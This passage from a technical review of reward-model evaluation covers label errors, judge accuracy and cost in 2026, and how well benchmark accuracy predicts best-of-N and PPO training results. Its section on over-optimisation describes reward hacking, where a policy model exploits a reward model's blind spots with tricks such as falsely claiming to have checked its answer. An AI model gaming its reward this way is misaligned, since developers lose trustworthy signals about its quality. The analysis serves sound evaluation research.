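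Builders can then correct a wrong label or drop the pair. They shouldn't drop every pair where strong models disagree with the label, because that automatically raises those models' scores and removes valid traps like the six science questions. The person who decides should therefore not see the models' choices. Checking a random sample of pairs also gives an estimate of e, the label error rate, for the whole benchmark. If 10 of 200 randomly chosen labels are wrong, the estimate is 5%, give or take three percentage points.

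Pairs with two acceptable responses need a different solution. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs with a strong preference, which makes the labels cleaner but the test easier. A benchmark can also accept several answers, as RewardBench 2 does in its Ties subset, or give half credit for either choice.

Scores on corrected labels can't be compared with scores on the original ones, so it is best to publish both. Song and colleagues did this for their Qwen model, which scored 68.5% on the original test set and 69.2% after they corrected or removed the 191 labels. Land and Bikel have published their list of suspect items, so anyone who has kept a reward model's result for each item can recalculate its score without running the model again.

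## How accurate are the models of 2026, and where do they fail?

Wrong labels limit how high a model can score, and the best models of 2026 have about reached that limit on the first RewardBench. In the largest recent side-by-side comparison, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested seventeen judges: JEV, fourteen general chat models and two reward models. The reward models were the classifier Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and PairRM, a small model from 2023.

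Every judge compared 1,500 RewardBench pairs and JudgeBench's 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses, each pair once and in random order. All the judges except the two reward models also checked 3,000 short answers from HaluEval against supplied evidence. The chat models had to give a probability for each label without an explanation, as JEV does, and most of the reasoning models ran at a low-effort setting. Their scores may therefore understate how well they could do with more reasoning.

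The table gives accuracy in per cent for nine of the judges, and the fee for 1,000 judgements.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Fee ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 87.4 | 5.04 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 94.0 | 71.1 | runs locally |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9 | 93.1 | 6.09 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 92.8 | 74.3 | 3.02–5.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 93.1 | 12.18 |
| JEV | 92.5 | 78.6 | 0.04 |
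| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 5.89 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1 | 64.0 | 0.39 |
| PairRM | 65.5 | 54.3 | runs locally |

Nine of the seventeen judges scored between 92.1% and 94.3% on RewardBench. On JudgeBench the same nine ranged from 71.1% to 93.1%.

Land and Bikel's audit helps explain why top judges have such similar scores on RewardBench. In a sample with this mix of categories, their method would flag about 6% of the labels. If all of those labels were wrong, a perfect judge would score about 94%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Skywork's classifier already score about that much. Judges in this range may not be equally good. When a person settled the disputed labels in a 400-pair sample, GPT-6's lead over JEV grew from 1.3 to 3.0 points.

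JudgeBench may also soon stop separating the best models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on it in 2024, when a judge had to pick the better response in both orders of presentation. GPT-6 would score at least 92% under that rule, because swapping the order changed its verdict on fewer than 1% of the pairs. The audit flagged about 9% of JudgeBench's labels, so GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 are probably close to the ceiling.

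### Which pairs separate the judges?

Li and colleagues sorted 4,850 items, including the HaluEval answers, by how many of the other 13 chat-style judges got each one wrong.

| Other judges that were wrong | Items | JEV (%) | GPT-6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,286 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| 1–2 | 639 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| 3–5 | 359 | 71.9 | 85.0 |
| 6–9 | 255 | 40.8 | 56.1 |
| 10–13 | 311 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

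JEV and GPT-6 are level on the easy items and on the items that nearly every judge misses, many of which have doubtful labels. The whole gap between them comes from the items that three to nine judges missed. The gap is wider on the JudgeBench pairs in that group, where JEV trailed by 28.9 points when three to five judges failed and by 42.2 points when six to nine did. On more than two thirds of all items, all 13 judges were right, and a benchmark made mostly of such items will give every competent judge about the same score.

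Li and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing what a judge can tell by reading a response from what it has to work out. For example, a judge can tell by reading whether a response refuses a request, but it has to follow the arithmetic to check a worked solution for the area of a cube. The table groups the results by skill across several benchmarks.

| Skill | JEV (%) | GPT-6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
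| Refusing harmful requests | 96.5 | 94.5 |
| Chat quality | 86.1 | 83.9 |
| Agreement with supplied evidence | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Helping with harmless requests | 88.3 | 89.9 |
| Expert knowledge | 83.9 | 90.9 |
| Instruction following | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Code | 78.8 | 91.7 |
| Maths | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 68.4 | 95.9 |

The results for code support the explanation, because code pairs include both types of verdict. On RewardBench's code pairs, where the bug is visible in the program, JEV scored 100% and GPT-6 99.3%. On JudgeBench's coding pairs, where the judge has to trace what the program does, JEV scored 76.2% and GPT-6 97.6%. JudgeBench has only 42 of these pairs, but the gap on RM-Bench's code pairs is also large, at 16.7 points.

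Instruction following fits the distinction between reading and deriving less well. JEV matched GPT-6 on LLMBar's ordinary pairs but trailed by 18.2 points on its Neighbor pairs, where the judge doesn't need to calculate anything and only has to notice that the rejected response answers a different question. Li and colleagues also made these comparisons after collecting the results and sorted the pairs by dataset, so the distinction is useful for describing where JEV fails but hasn't been properly tested as an explanation of why.

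Skywork's classifier shows a similar contrast, scoring 94.0% on RewardBench and 71.1% on JudgeBench. Like JEV, it answers without writing anything out first. Reasoning alone doesn't close the gap, since Qwen3.8 27B scored only 74.3% on JudgeBench with low-effort reasoning. JEV's accuracy is also no longer unusual. Li and colleagues ran 21 open-weight models with the same kind of interface, and the best scored 82.6% on JudgeBench.

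### Does style still mislead them?

Li and colleagues tested GPT-6, JEV and Skywork's classifier on 500 RM-Bench prompts, using all nine style combinations in both orders. The last row of the table comes from *Patterning in Practice* and covers the whole benchmark.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.3 | 91.8 | 90.1 |
| JEV | 89.4 | 85.4 | 76.6 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 91.9 | 87.3 | 70.6 |
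| Skywork V2 (Llama-3.1-8B, 40 million pairs) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

GPT-6 was 1.7 points less accurate when the wrong answer had the richer style than when both answers had the same style. The drop was 8.8 points for JEV and 16.8 for Skywork's Qwen-based classifier. That classifier still scored well above the best model of 2024, which got 46.6% on the hard pairs.

The rest of GPT-6's drop may have little to do with style. Its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 77.4% in chat and by less than a point in code, and it rose slightly in maths and safety. In chat, the audit flagged 32% of the hard labels and 13% of the same-style ones. If all of the flagged labels were wrong, a perfect judge's accuracy would also fall, from 87% on the same-style labels to 68% on the hard ones.

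The Llama-based Skywork model is a small classifier that scores very well on hard pairs. But its 96.9% on same-style pairs is above the roughly 92% a perfect judge would get if every flagged label were wrong. Land and Bikel had already found that a closely related Skywork model agreed with suspect labels unusually often, so the Llama-based model's lead over GPT-6 on RM-Bench is weak evidence that it judges better.

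### RewardBench 2 since 2025

When Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2 in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash led with 77.2%, and none of the top 25 models scored above 55.3% on following precise instructions. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists RewardBench 2 scores of 84.1% for the Llama-based Skywork classifier and 82.3% for Auto-Rubric, a system that has Qwen3-32B judge responses against written criteria. RRM-32B, a reward model that reasons before giving a verdict, scored 70.1%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database with results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

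Average scores don't show that models can be strong on opposite kinds of task. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a judge that uses criteria learned from data. This judge scored 81.9% on precise instructions, where a Skywork classifier scored 64.1%, but only 72.4% on safety, where Skywork scored 96.7%. Both results need some caution, because about a fifth of the precise-instruction labels are suspect and a rule that always prefers refusals would do very well on the safety items.

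A high score on RewardBench 2 also doesn't guarantee a good one on other benchmarks. QRM-Gemma-2-27B came second on RewardBench 2 in 2025 with 76.7%. *Diffusion Reward Models*, by Wang and colleagues, reports that the same model scored 57.5% on JudgeBench, 54.8% on PPE's correctness pairs and 52.3% on PPE's human votes, which is not much better than guessing. Either the model does well on an unusually narrow range of tasks or an evaluator used the wrong number from its output.

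There is little evidence of how well the strongest chat models do on RewardBench 2. Li and colleagues tested models on 100 of its prompts, excluding Ties. GPT-6 scored 75%, JEV 73% and Skywork's Qwen-based classifier 79%. With so few prompts, the 95% interval around each score is about eight or nine points either way, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Nobody seems to have published pairwise scores for the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

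### Tests outside the general benchmarks

Of Skywork's two classifiers with 8 billion parameters, the one that scores higher on the general benchmarks scores lower on other tests. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and all are pairwise except RewardBench 2's.

| Test | Llama-based | Qwen-based |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 78.2 |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | 82.6 |
| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 73.4 |
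| *RMGAP* (differing preferences) | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| *LegalRewardBench* (law) | 70.9 | 78.1 |
| *PRMB* (counselling) | 73.1 | 83.7 |

One would expect this reversal if training had tuned the Llama-based model to the general benchmarks. Differences between the underlying language models could also explain some of it. *LegalRewardBench* is in Chinese, for instance, which probably favours a model built on Qwen.

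The four responses in each *RMGAP* set differ in features such as formality and technicality, and each suits a different prompt. The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested picked the response that suited the prompt only 49.27% of the time. Classifiers did worst on maths and code, where the responses had already passed a correctness check, so spotting errors did not help.

For *LegalRewardBench*, Huang and colleagues collected answers to legal questions from about 30 models. Annotators with legal training wrote criteria for each question, and a program or a language model scored the answers. A person then checked each pair of answers, and the benchmark kept only the 1,331 pairs on which that person agreed with the scoring. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.9%, almost nine points more than the best classifier. On the first RewardBench, by contrast, a small classifier can match the best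 chat models. Two annotators agreed with each other on about 84% of a small sample, excluding ties, so Claude may be closer to the highest achievable score than 86.9% suggests.

*PRMB* covers cognitive behavioural therapy. The chosen reply comes from the original counselling case, and the rejected one from a language model told to include a subtle fault, such as judging the client. The best of the sixteen reward models, a Llama-based classifier from Ai2, scored 86.5%. Zhou and colleagues also had three licensed practitioners judge 200 of the pairs. The practitioners' majority vote matched the label on 96%, well above any of the reward models, although none of the strongest chat models were tested. The same Ai2 classifier scored only 68.9% on the legal pairs.

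### When does a reasoning judge earn its price?

At the fees in Li and colleagues' comparison, replacing JEV with GPT-5.6 would give 145 more correct verdicts per 1,000 JudgeBench pairs, at about 4 cents per additional correct verdict. The real cost is somewhat higher because JudgeBench pairs are longer than average. On RewardBench, the switch would give four more per 1,000, at about $1.50 each, and that difference could be due to chance. GPT-6 costs twice as much as GPT-5.6 and was no more accurate on RewardBench or on the harder pairs in JudgeBench.

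A developer can also combine the two kinds of judge. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when JEV gave one response a probability of at least 0.9, averaged over both orders of the responses, and sent the remaining pairs to GPT-6. On 1,340 RewardBench pairs, the combination scored 93.7%, against 92.4% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 27% as much. On 270 JudgeBench pairs, it scored 92.2%, against 93.0% for GPT-6 alone, and saved only a third of the fee because 65% of the pairs went to GPT-6.

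They then tried the method on 570 new pairs, drawn from PPE and the JudgeBench pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 100 labelled pairs to choose a stricter threshold for each source. JEV alone scored 76.1%, while the combination and GPT-6 alone both scored 90.2%. The combination still saved a quarter of GPT-6's fee.

This works only if the cheap judge has low confidence when it is wrong. When JEV was at least 90% confident on RM-Bench, it was wrong on 1.5% of the easy pairs and 7.9% of the hard ones. A wide gap between a classifier's scores likewise doesn't guarantee that it can judge a difficult problem. Li and colleagues accepted Skywork's choice when its two scores differed by at least 4, and the combination beat GPT-6 by 2.8 points on RewardBench but fell 6.7 points short of it on JudgeBench.

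Cheap judges look less useful in studies of other tasks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch compared JEV with low-priced chat models that graded answers against written criteria. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the chat models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, so using them as a second judge saved money but hardly improved on the best single judge.

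*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) measured how closely cheap judges agree with two stronger models on customer-service tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a chat model, scored 0.60 overall, and JEV scored 0.51. On pairwise verdicts, the four best judges of JEV's type had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.19 to 0.39. If the two possible verdicts are equally common, kappa equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs with matching verdicts, so p is about 60 to 70%. Versions with 9 billion parameters had less than half the agreement of those with 27 billion.

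Developers who already have reference answers may not need to pay for a larger model to judge responses. When Huang and colleagues added a reference answer to the prompt for each legal question, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, rose from 77.8% to 86.1%. That is almost as high as Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy without reference answers. With them, Claude's accuracy rose to 91.8%.

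## Does higher accuracy lead to better results when the reward model is used?

Higher accuracy usually leads to better results in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, accuracy helps to rule out bad reward models but is a poor guide for choosing among decent ones. One reason is that reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order. It also keeps changing the responses that the reward model scores.

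### Choosing the best of several responses

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of best-of-N sampling. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, which included maths, code and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then scored the responses, and the researchers graded only the one it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' average grades had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

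Among the subsets of RewardBench 2, Factuality had the highest overall correlation with results on the seven benchmarks. The Math subset predicted results in maths and code well. Focus and Ties predicted results less well, probably because none of the benchmarks tests the skills they measure.

The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak policy model. Stronger ones got more of their 16 responses right, which left less room for the reward model to improve the results, so a developer with a strong policy model may gain less from a more accurate reward model. The wide range of reward models also helps to produce a high correlation. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 of them, for which the correlation works out at 0.92. It falls to 0.66 without the three that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed labels. The lower figure is closer to a developer's situation, since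 developers wouldn't consider using a reward model trained that way.

A simple model shows why accuracy should matter here. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, treat a reward model's score as the response's true quality plus independent noise, with both following a bell curve. If ρ is the correlation between score and true quality, pairwise accuracy p on the policy model's responses is

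p = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so ρ = sin(π(p − 1/2)).

The best of 16 responses is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one. The response that the reward model scores highest is better by ρ times that amount, where ρ is the correlation between the model's scores and the responses' true quality.

| Pairwise accuracy (%) | ρ | Quality of the pick, in standard deviations above average |
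|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 75 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| 90 | 0.95 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.77 |

Even under these ideal conditions, raising accuracy from 90% to 100% adds only 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 for raising it from 60% to 75%.

### Results of reinforcement learning level off

Malik and colleagues also used each of the 17 reward models, in separate runs, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. Before this training, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table groups the reward models by how they were made.

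| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

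The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

In the first row, a 19-point difference on RewardBench 2 had almost no effect on the trained policy model. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. Accuracy still matters among the least accurate reward models, since the worst reversed-label model lowered the policy model's score to 38.0.

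The result in the last row is the most surprising. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.9, also ranked first of the 17 at picking the best of 16 responses, but training with it raised the policy model's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Training with a reward model that scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 raised the policy model's score to 60.2. Without the three reversed-label models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about −0.7.

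Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in lineage between the reward model and the model being trained. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models share the base model Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta and Ai2 trained it further in different ways. The gap persisted when the researchers changed the penalty for drifting from the starting point. But only three reward models had the mismatched lineage, and the experiment doesn't show why the mismatch led to worse results. It also didn't include reward models from a more distant family, such as Qwen, because PPO is complicated to run when the reward model and the trained model split text into tokens differently.

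The results may also make the weaker reward models look safer than they are. For each one, the researchers reported the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy model) from any point in training. If a policy model improved at first and then got worse, the table would show only the improvement.

### Which scores predicted human votes?

Frick and colleagues tested reward models by having people vote on the policy models trained with them. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored the responses. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days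 in September 2024.

The Arena score works like a chess rating. The table sets it beside each reward model's accuracy on PPE's right-against-wrong pairs.

| Reward model used | Arena score after training | Accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 60 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61 |
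| *No further training* | *1178* | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 63 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61 |

Training with four of the nine reward models did not improve the policy model. The best and worst of the trained copies are 44 points apart, so users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of many closely ranked copies is uncertain.

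Accuracy on PPE's human votes was the best single predictor of the Arena scores. Accuracy on the correctness pairs also predicted them, with maths the most predictive subject. How well a reward model ranked whole language models was almost useless as a predictor. Skywork's Gemma-based reward model had ranked language models nearly as people did, but the policy model trained with it scored slightly below its starting point.

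Reward models' accuracy in their weaker categories correlated more strongly with the Arena scores than their average accuracy did. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers scored each reward model by its accuracy near the bottom of its range across categories. They suggest that a policy model can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. Frick and colleagues had chosen popular models that already did well on RewardBench, and the remaining differences among them may reflect little more than tuning to the benchmark. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a higher RewardBench score makes a reward model worse.

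The positive results also call for caution. The paper's headline correlation is 0.77, but with only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared more than 70 combinations of metric and category, so the best result is probably partly due to luck. Their version of DPO used only the order of the scores, so the experiment resembles best-of-N sampling followed by training. It provides little evidence about PPO, which uses the scores themselves.

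### How much can four reward models establish?

Liu and colleagues report that RM-Bench predicts PPO results better than RewardBench does. They compared four Tulu 2.5 reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, with the policy models trained using them. The correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance on maths, code and safety tasks was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51).

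With only four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of 0.45. The published p-values fit 12 points, which suggests the researchers counted each reward model once in each of three domains. Those points aren't independent, because a poor reward model can give bad results in all three domains. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.4 to 0.7 for RewardBench. These intervals overlap too much for the experiment to show which benchmark better predicts results.

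Liu and colleagues also found that reward models with higher accuracy on hard chat pairs produced policy models that relied less on length and formatting. This trend depends largely on one reward model, which scored 53% on those pairs, while the other three scored between 13% and 20%.

### Why can equally accurate reward models produce different policies?

It is hard to study this with real human preferences, because nobody can look up the true quality of a response. Wen and colleagues got around the problem by training ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each one in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination they measured

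share of gain achieved = (true gain from optimising the copy) / (true gain from optimising the truth).

The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench prompts and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. The paper calls the relationship weak, which seems to understate it a little, but copies with similar accuracy often led to quite different results.

Part of the reason is over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. The policy model finds responses that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In the bell-curve model above, noise makes the gains smaller than the scores suggest, but picking from more responses never lowers average quality. Wen and colleagues saw roughly that pattern when they treated one of their reward models as the truth. When they used another instead, quality dropped under nearly all of the copies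 as optimisation continued, even where accuracy was similar.

The results depend on which mistakes a reward model makes. Suppose that one in every 100 responses from the policy model contains a trick, such as a confident claim to have checked the answer, and that these responses are bad but get the highest score of all. The reward model ranks everything else correctly. It is wrong only when exactly one response in a pair contains the trick, which happens in 2% of pairs, so its accuracy is 98%. But best-of-16 sampling will pick a trick response 15% of the time, and best-of-100 sampling 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can do even worse, because each update makes the trick more common. If another reward model were also 98% accurate but made mistakes only on pairs of responses of nearly equal quality, those mistakes would do almost no harm.

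Frick and colleagues saw over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling on the Python problems in PPE. With many of the reward models, the average quality of the chosen response eventually fell as the number of responses to choose from grew.

Reward models with similar accuracy have also produced different results in more recent training runs. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy model under the same conditions. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. This is only one pair of reward models, but a developer could not have predicted the collapse from accuracy and the reward curve alone.

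*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores tracked the quality of its reward models overall, but that a higher score didn't always lead to a better policy model on ArenaHard, a test of chat responses. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made the policy model's responses longer and longer. A 72-billion-parameter reward model kept lengths much more stable and led to the best ArenaHard results after adjusting for style. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a set of competition maths problems, but the choice of reward model hardly affected coding results.

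### What if the scores are too close together?

A reward model can also train a policy model poorly even when it ranks every response correctly. Suppose a policy model is learning to answer the question about soft-boiled eggs, and four responses are possible: excellent, good, poor and gibberish. Two reward models rank all four correctly, so both have 100% pairwise accuracy. Their scores also have the same average and nearly the same overall spread.

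| Response | Wide model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Good | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| Poor | −0.3 | 0.37 |
| Gibberish | −0.9 | −1.17 |

The policy model is already competent, so it writes each of the first three responses a third of the time and practically never writes gibberish. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each response has an adjustable number that determines its probability, and one update changes that number by

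step size × probability of the response × (its score − average score).

With a step size of 1, the wide model raises the excellent response's number by 0.2 and lowers the poor one's by 0.2. The probability of an excellent response rises from 33.3% to 40.2%. The narrow model's changes are 30 times smaller, so the probability rises only to 33.6%. For best-of-N sampling, the two models would be equally good because they always make the same choice.

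Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance, which is the average squared distance between a response's score and the average score, taken over the responses the policy model actually writes. In the example it is 0.24 for the wide model and 0.00027 for the narrow one. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

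The narrow model's variance is 900 times smaller, so this minimum is nearly ten times longer. The result applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own score, however accurate the reward model is. *MMR1* (2025) has a complementary theorem that the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes how developers already use this idea, either by dropping prompts that the policy model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, or by choosing prompts with more varied rewards more often.

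Reward variance also depends on the policy model. If a weaker policy model wrote only excellent responses and gibberish, the narrow model would separate them by 1.58 points, almost as much as the wide model's 1.8, and would train that policy well. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that different reward models can be best for different starting policies, and they observed this with public reward models and several small language models.

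Multiplying the narrow model's scores by 30 may not help. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in early experiments, and it didn't change the pattern. One likely reason is that real scores contain errors. If the excellent response leads by only 0.02, a small error can reverse the order, and multiplying the scores enlarges the error as much as the lead.

### Testing the theory

To test this in practice, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the ground truth and trained five reward models to imitate it. Each was trained on a different mix of response pairs from the policy model (a version of Pythia-2.8B) and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. A sixth reward model ranked responses as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

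| Training prompts with the policy model's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy model's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| *True ranking, squeezed scores* | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were squeezed close together raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

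Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlation for accuracy is partly due to the design, because they built the squeezed model to be accurate but to improve the policy model slowly. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by accuracy on the policy model's own responses as by reward variance, and in nearly the reverse order by accuracy on UltraFeedback. A developer who relied on UltraFeedback, which contains other models' responses, would have picked the reward model with the lowest variance of the five and the lowest accuracy on the policy model's own responses.

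High variance in a reward model's scores isn't enough either. Among the public reward models the researchers tested, RM-Gemma-2B spread its scores most widely for every policy model's responses, and training with it raised its own scores the most. But it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match. A less accurate reward model can also lose an early lead, because the true reward levels off sooner and may fall with longer training.

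*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case that fits the theory. An 8-billion-parameter judge did well on a fixed set of test answers, but after 800 training steps it gave nearly the same reward to every response to a prompt. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge still separated the responses, and it trained the better policy model according to GPT-4o, an outside grader. The researchers looked at only eight groups of four responses for each judge. The larger judge may also have separated responses well at first, before the policy model learned to get top marks from it every time.

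### Can a better test predict training results?

A common proposal is to measure accuracy on responses from the policy model that the developer will train. This would have made a large difference in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but when Wen and colleagues tried it, accuracy's correlation with PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and its correlation with best-of-N results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The studies probably disagree because of how they made their reward models. Wen and colleagues' models differed in how many wrong labels they had learned from, and wrong labels should make a model worse on any kind of response. Razin and colleagues' models had learned from different kinds of response, so each was accurate on a different kind. Public reward models also come from different training data, so Razin and colleagues' study is the better guide to choosing among them.

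How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the prompts used to measure it. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N results in maths had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.29 with accuracy on chat prompts. Under PPO, maths prompts lost this advantage, and their correlation with results in maths was only 0.15. Perhaps training on one kind of prompt changes how the policy model answers the others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested the choice of prompts directly. Accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy model predicted its results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which had a negative correlation with them.

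Accuracy seems to predict results slightly better when it is measured with more responses per prompt. When Wen and colleagues went from two responses to five, the correlation between accuracy and results rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, but these increases are within the margin of error. More responses also take more work to label. With a fixed budget for comparisons, using more responses helped somewhat for best-of-N sampling but not significantly for PPO.

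The choice of pairs may matter more than their number. For best-of-N sampling, the most informative pairs contain a middling response and a poor one, while for PPO they contain an excellent response and a middling one. This makes sense because PPO pushes the policy model towards high-scoring responses, so the reward model then mostly compares good ones.

Other metrics have had little testing. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) measured the correlation between reward scores and correctness on maths answers that a policy model wrote before training. Three reward models had correlations of 0.66, 0.69 and 0.69, and the policy models trained with them solved 51.4%, 50.2% and 53.8% of 500 problems, respectively. Each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so the comparison can't show whether the metric predicts how well a policy model does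 after training.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, claims that its scores are more closely linked to results than those of two earlier personalised tests. Its rank correlations were 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, against 0.14 or less for the others. All the published correlations are consistent with a ranking of six reward models, and with six, a rank correlation must be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant. On a measure that gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, the benchmark scored 0.92 and 0.93, but the two older tests also scored about 0.7 despite ordering the reward models almost at random.

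The surest test of a reward model is still to train a policy model with it, but that takes a lot of computing. Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to run RewardBench 2 on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, while each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs. A developer can therefore use accuracy to make a shortlist, then train policy models with only the few reward models on it. For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend applying the top-ranked reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy model's own lineage, rather than simply downloading the top-ranked reward model.
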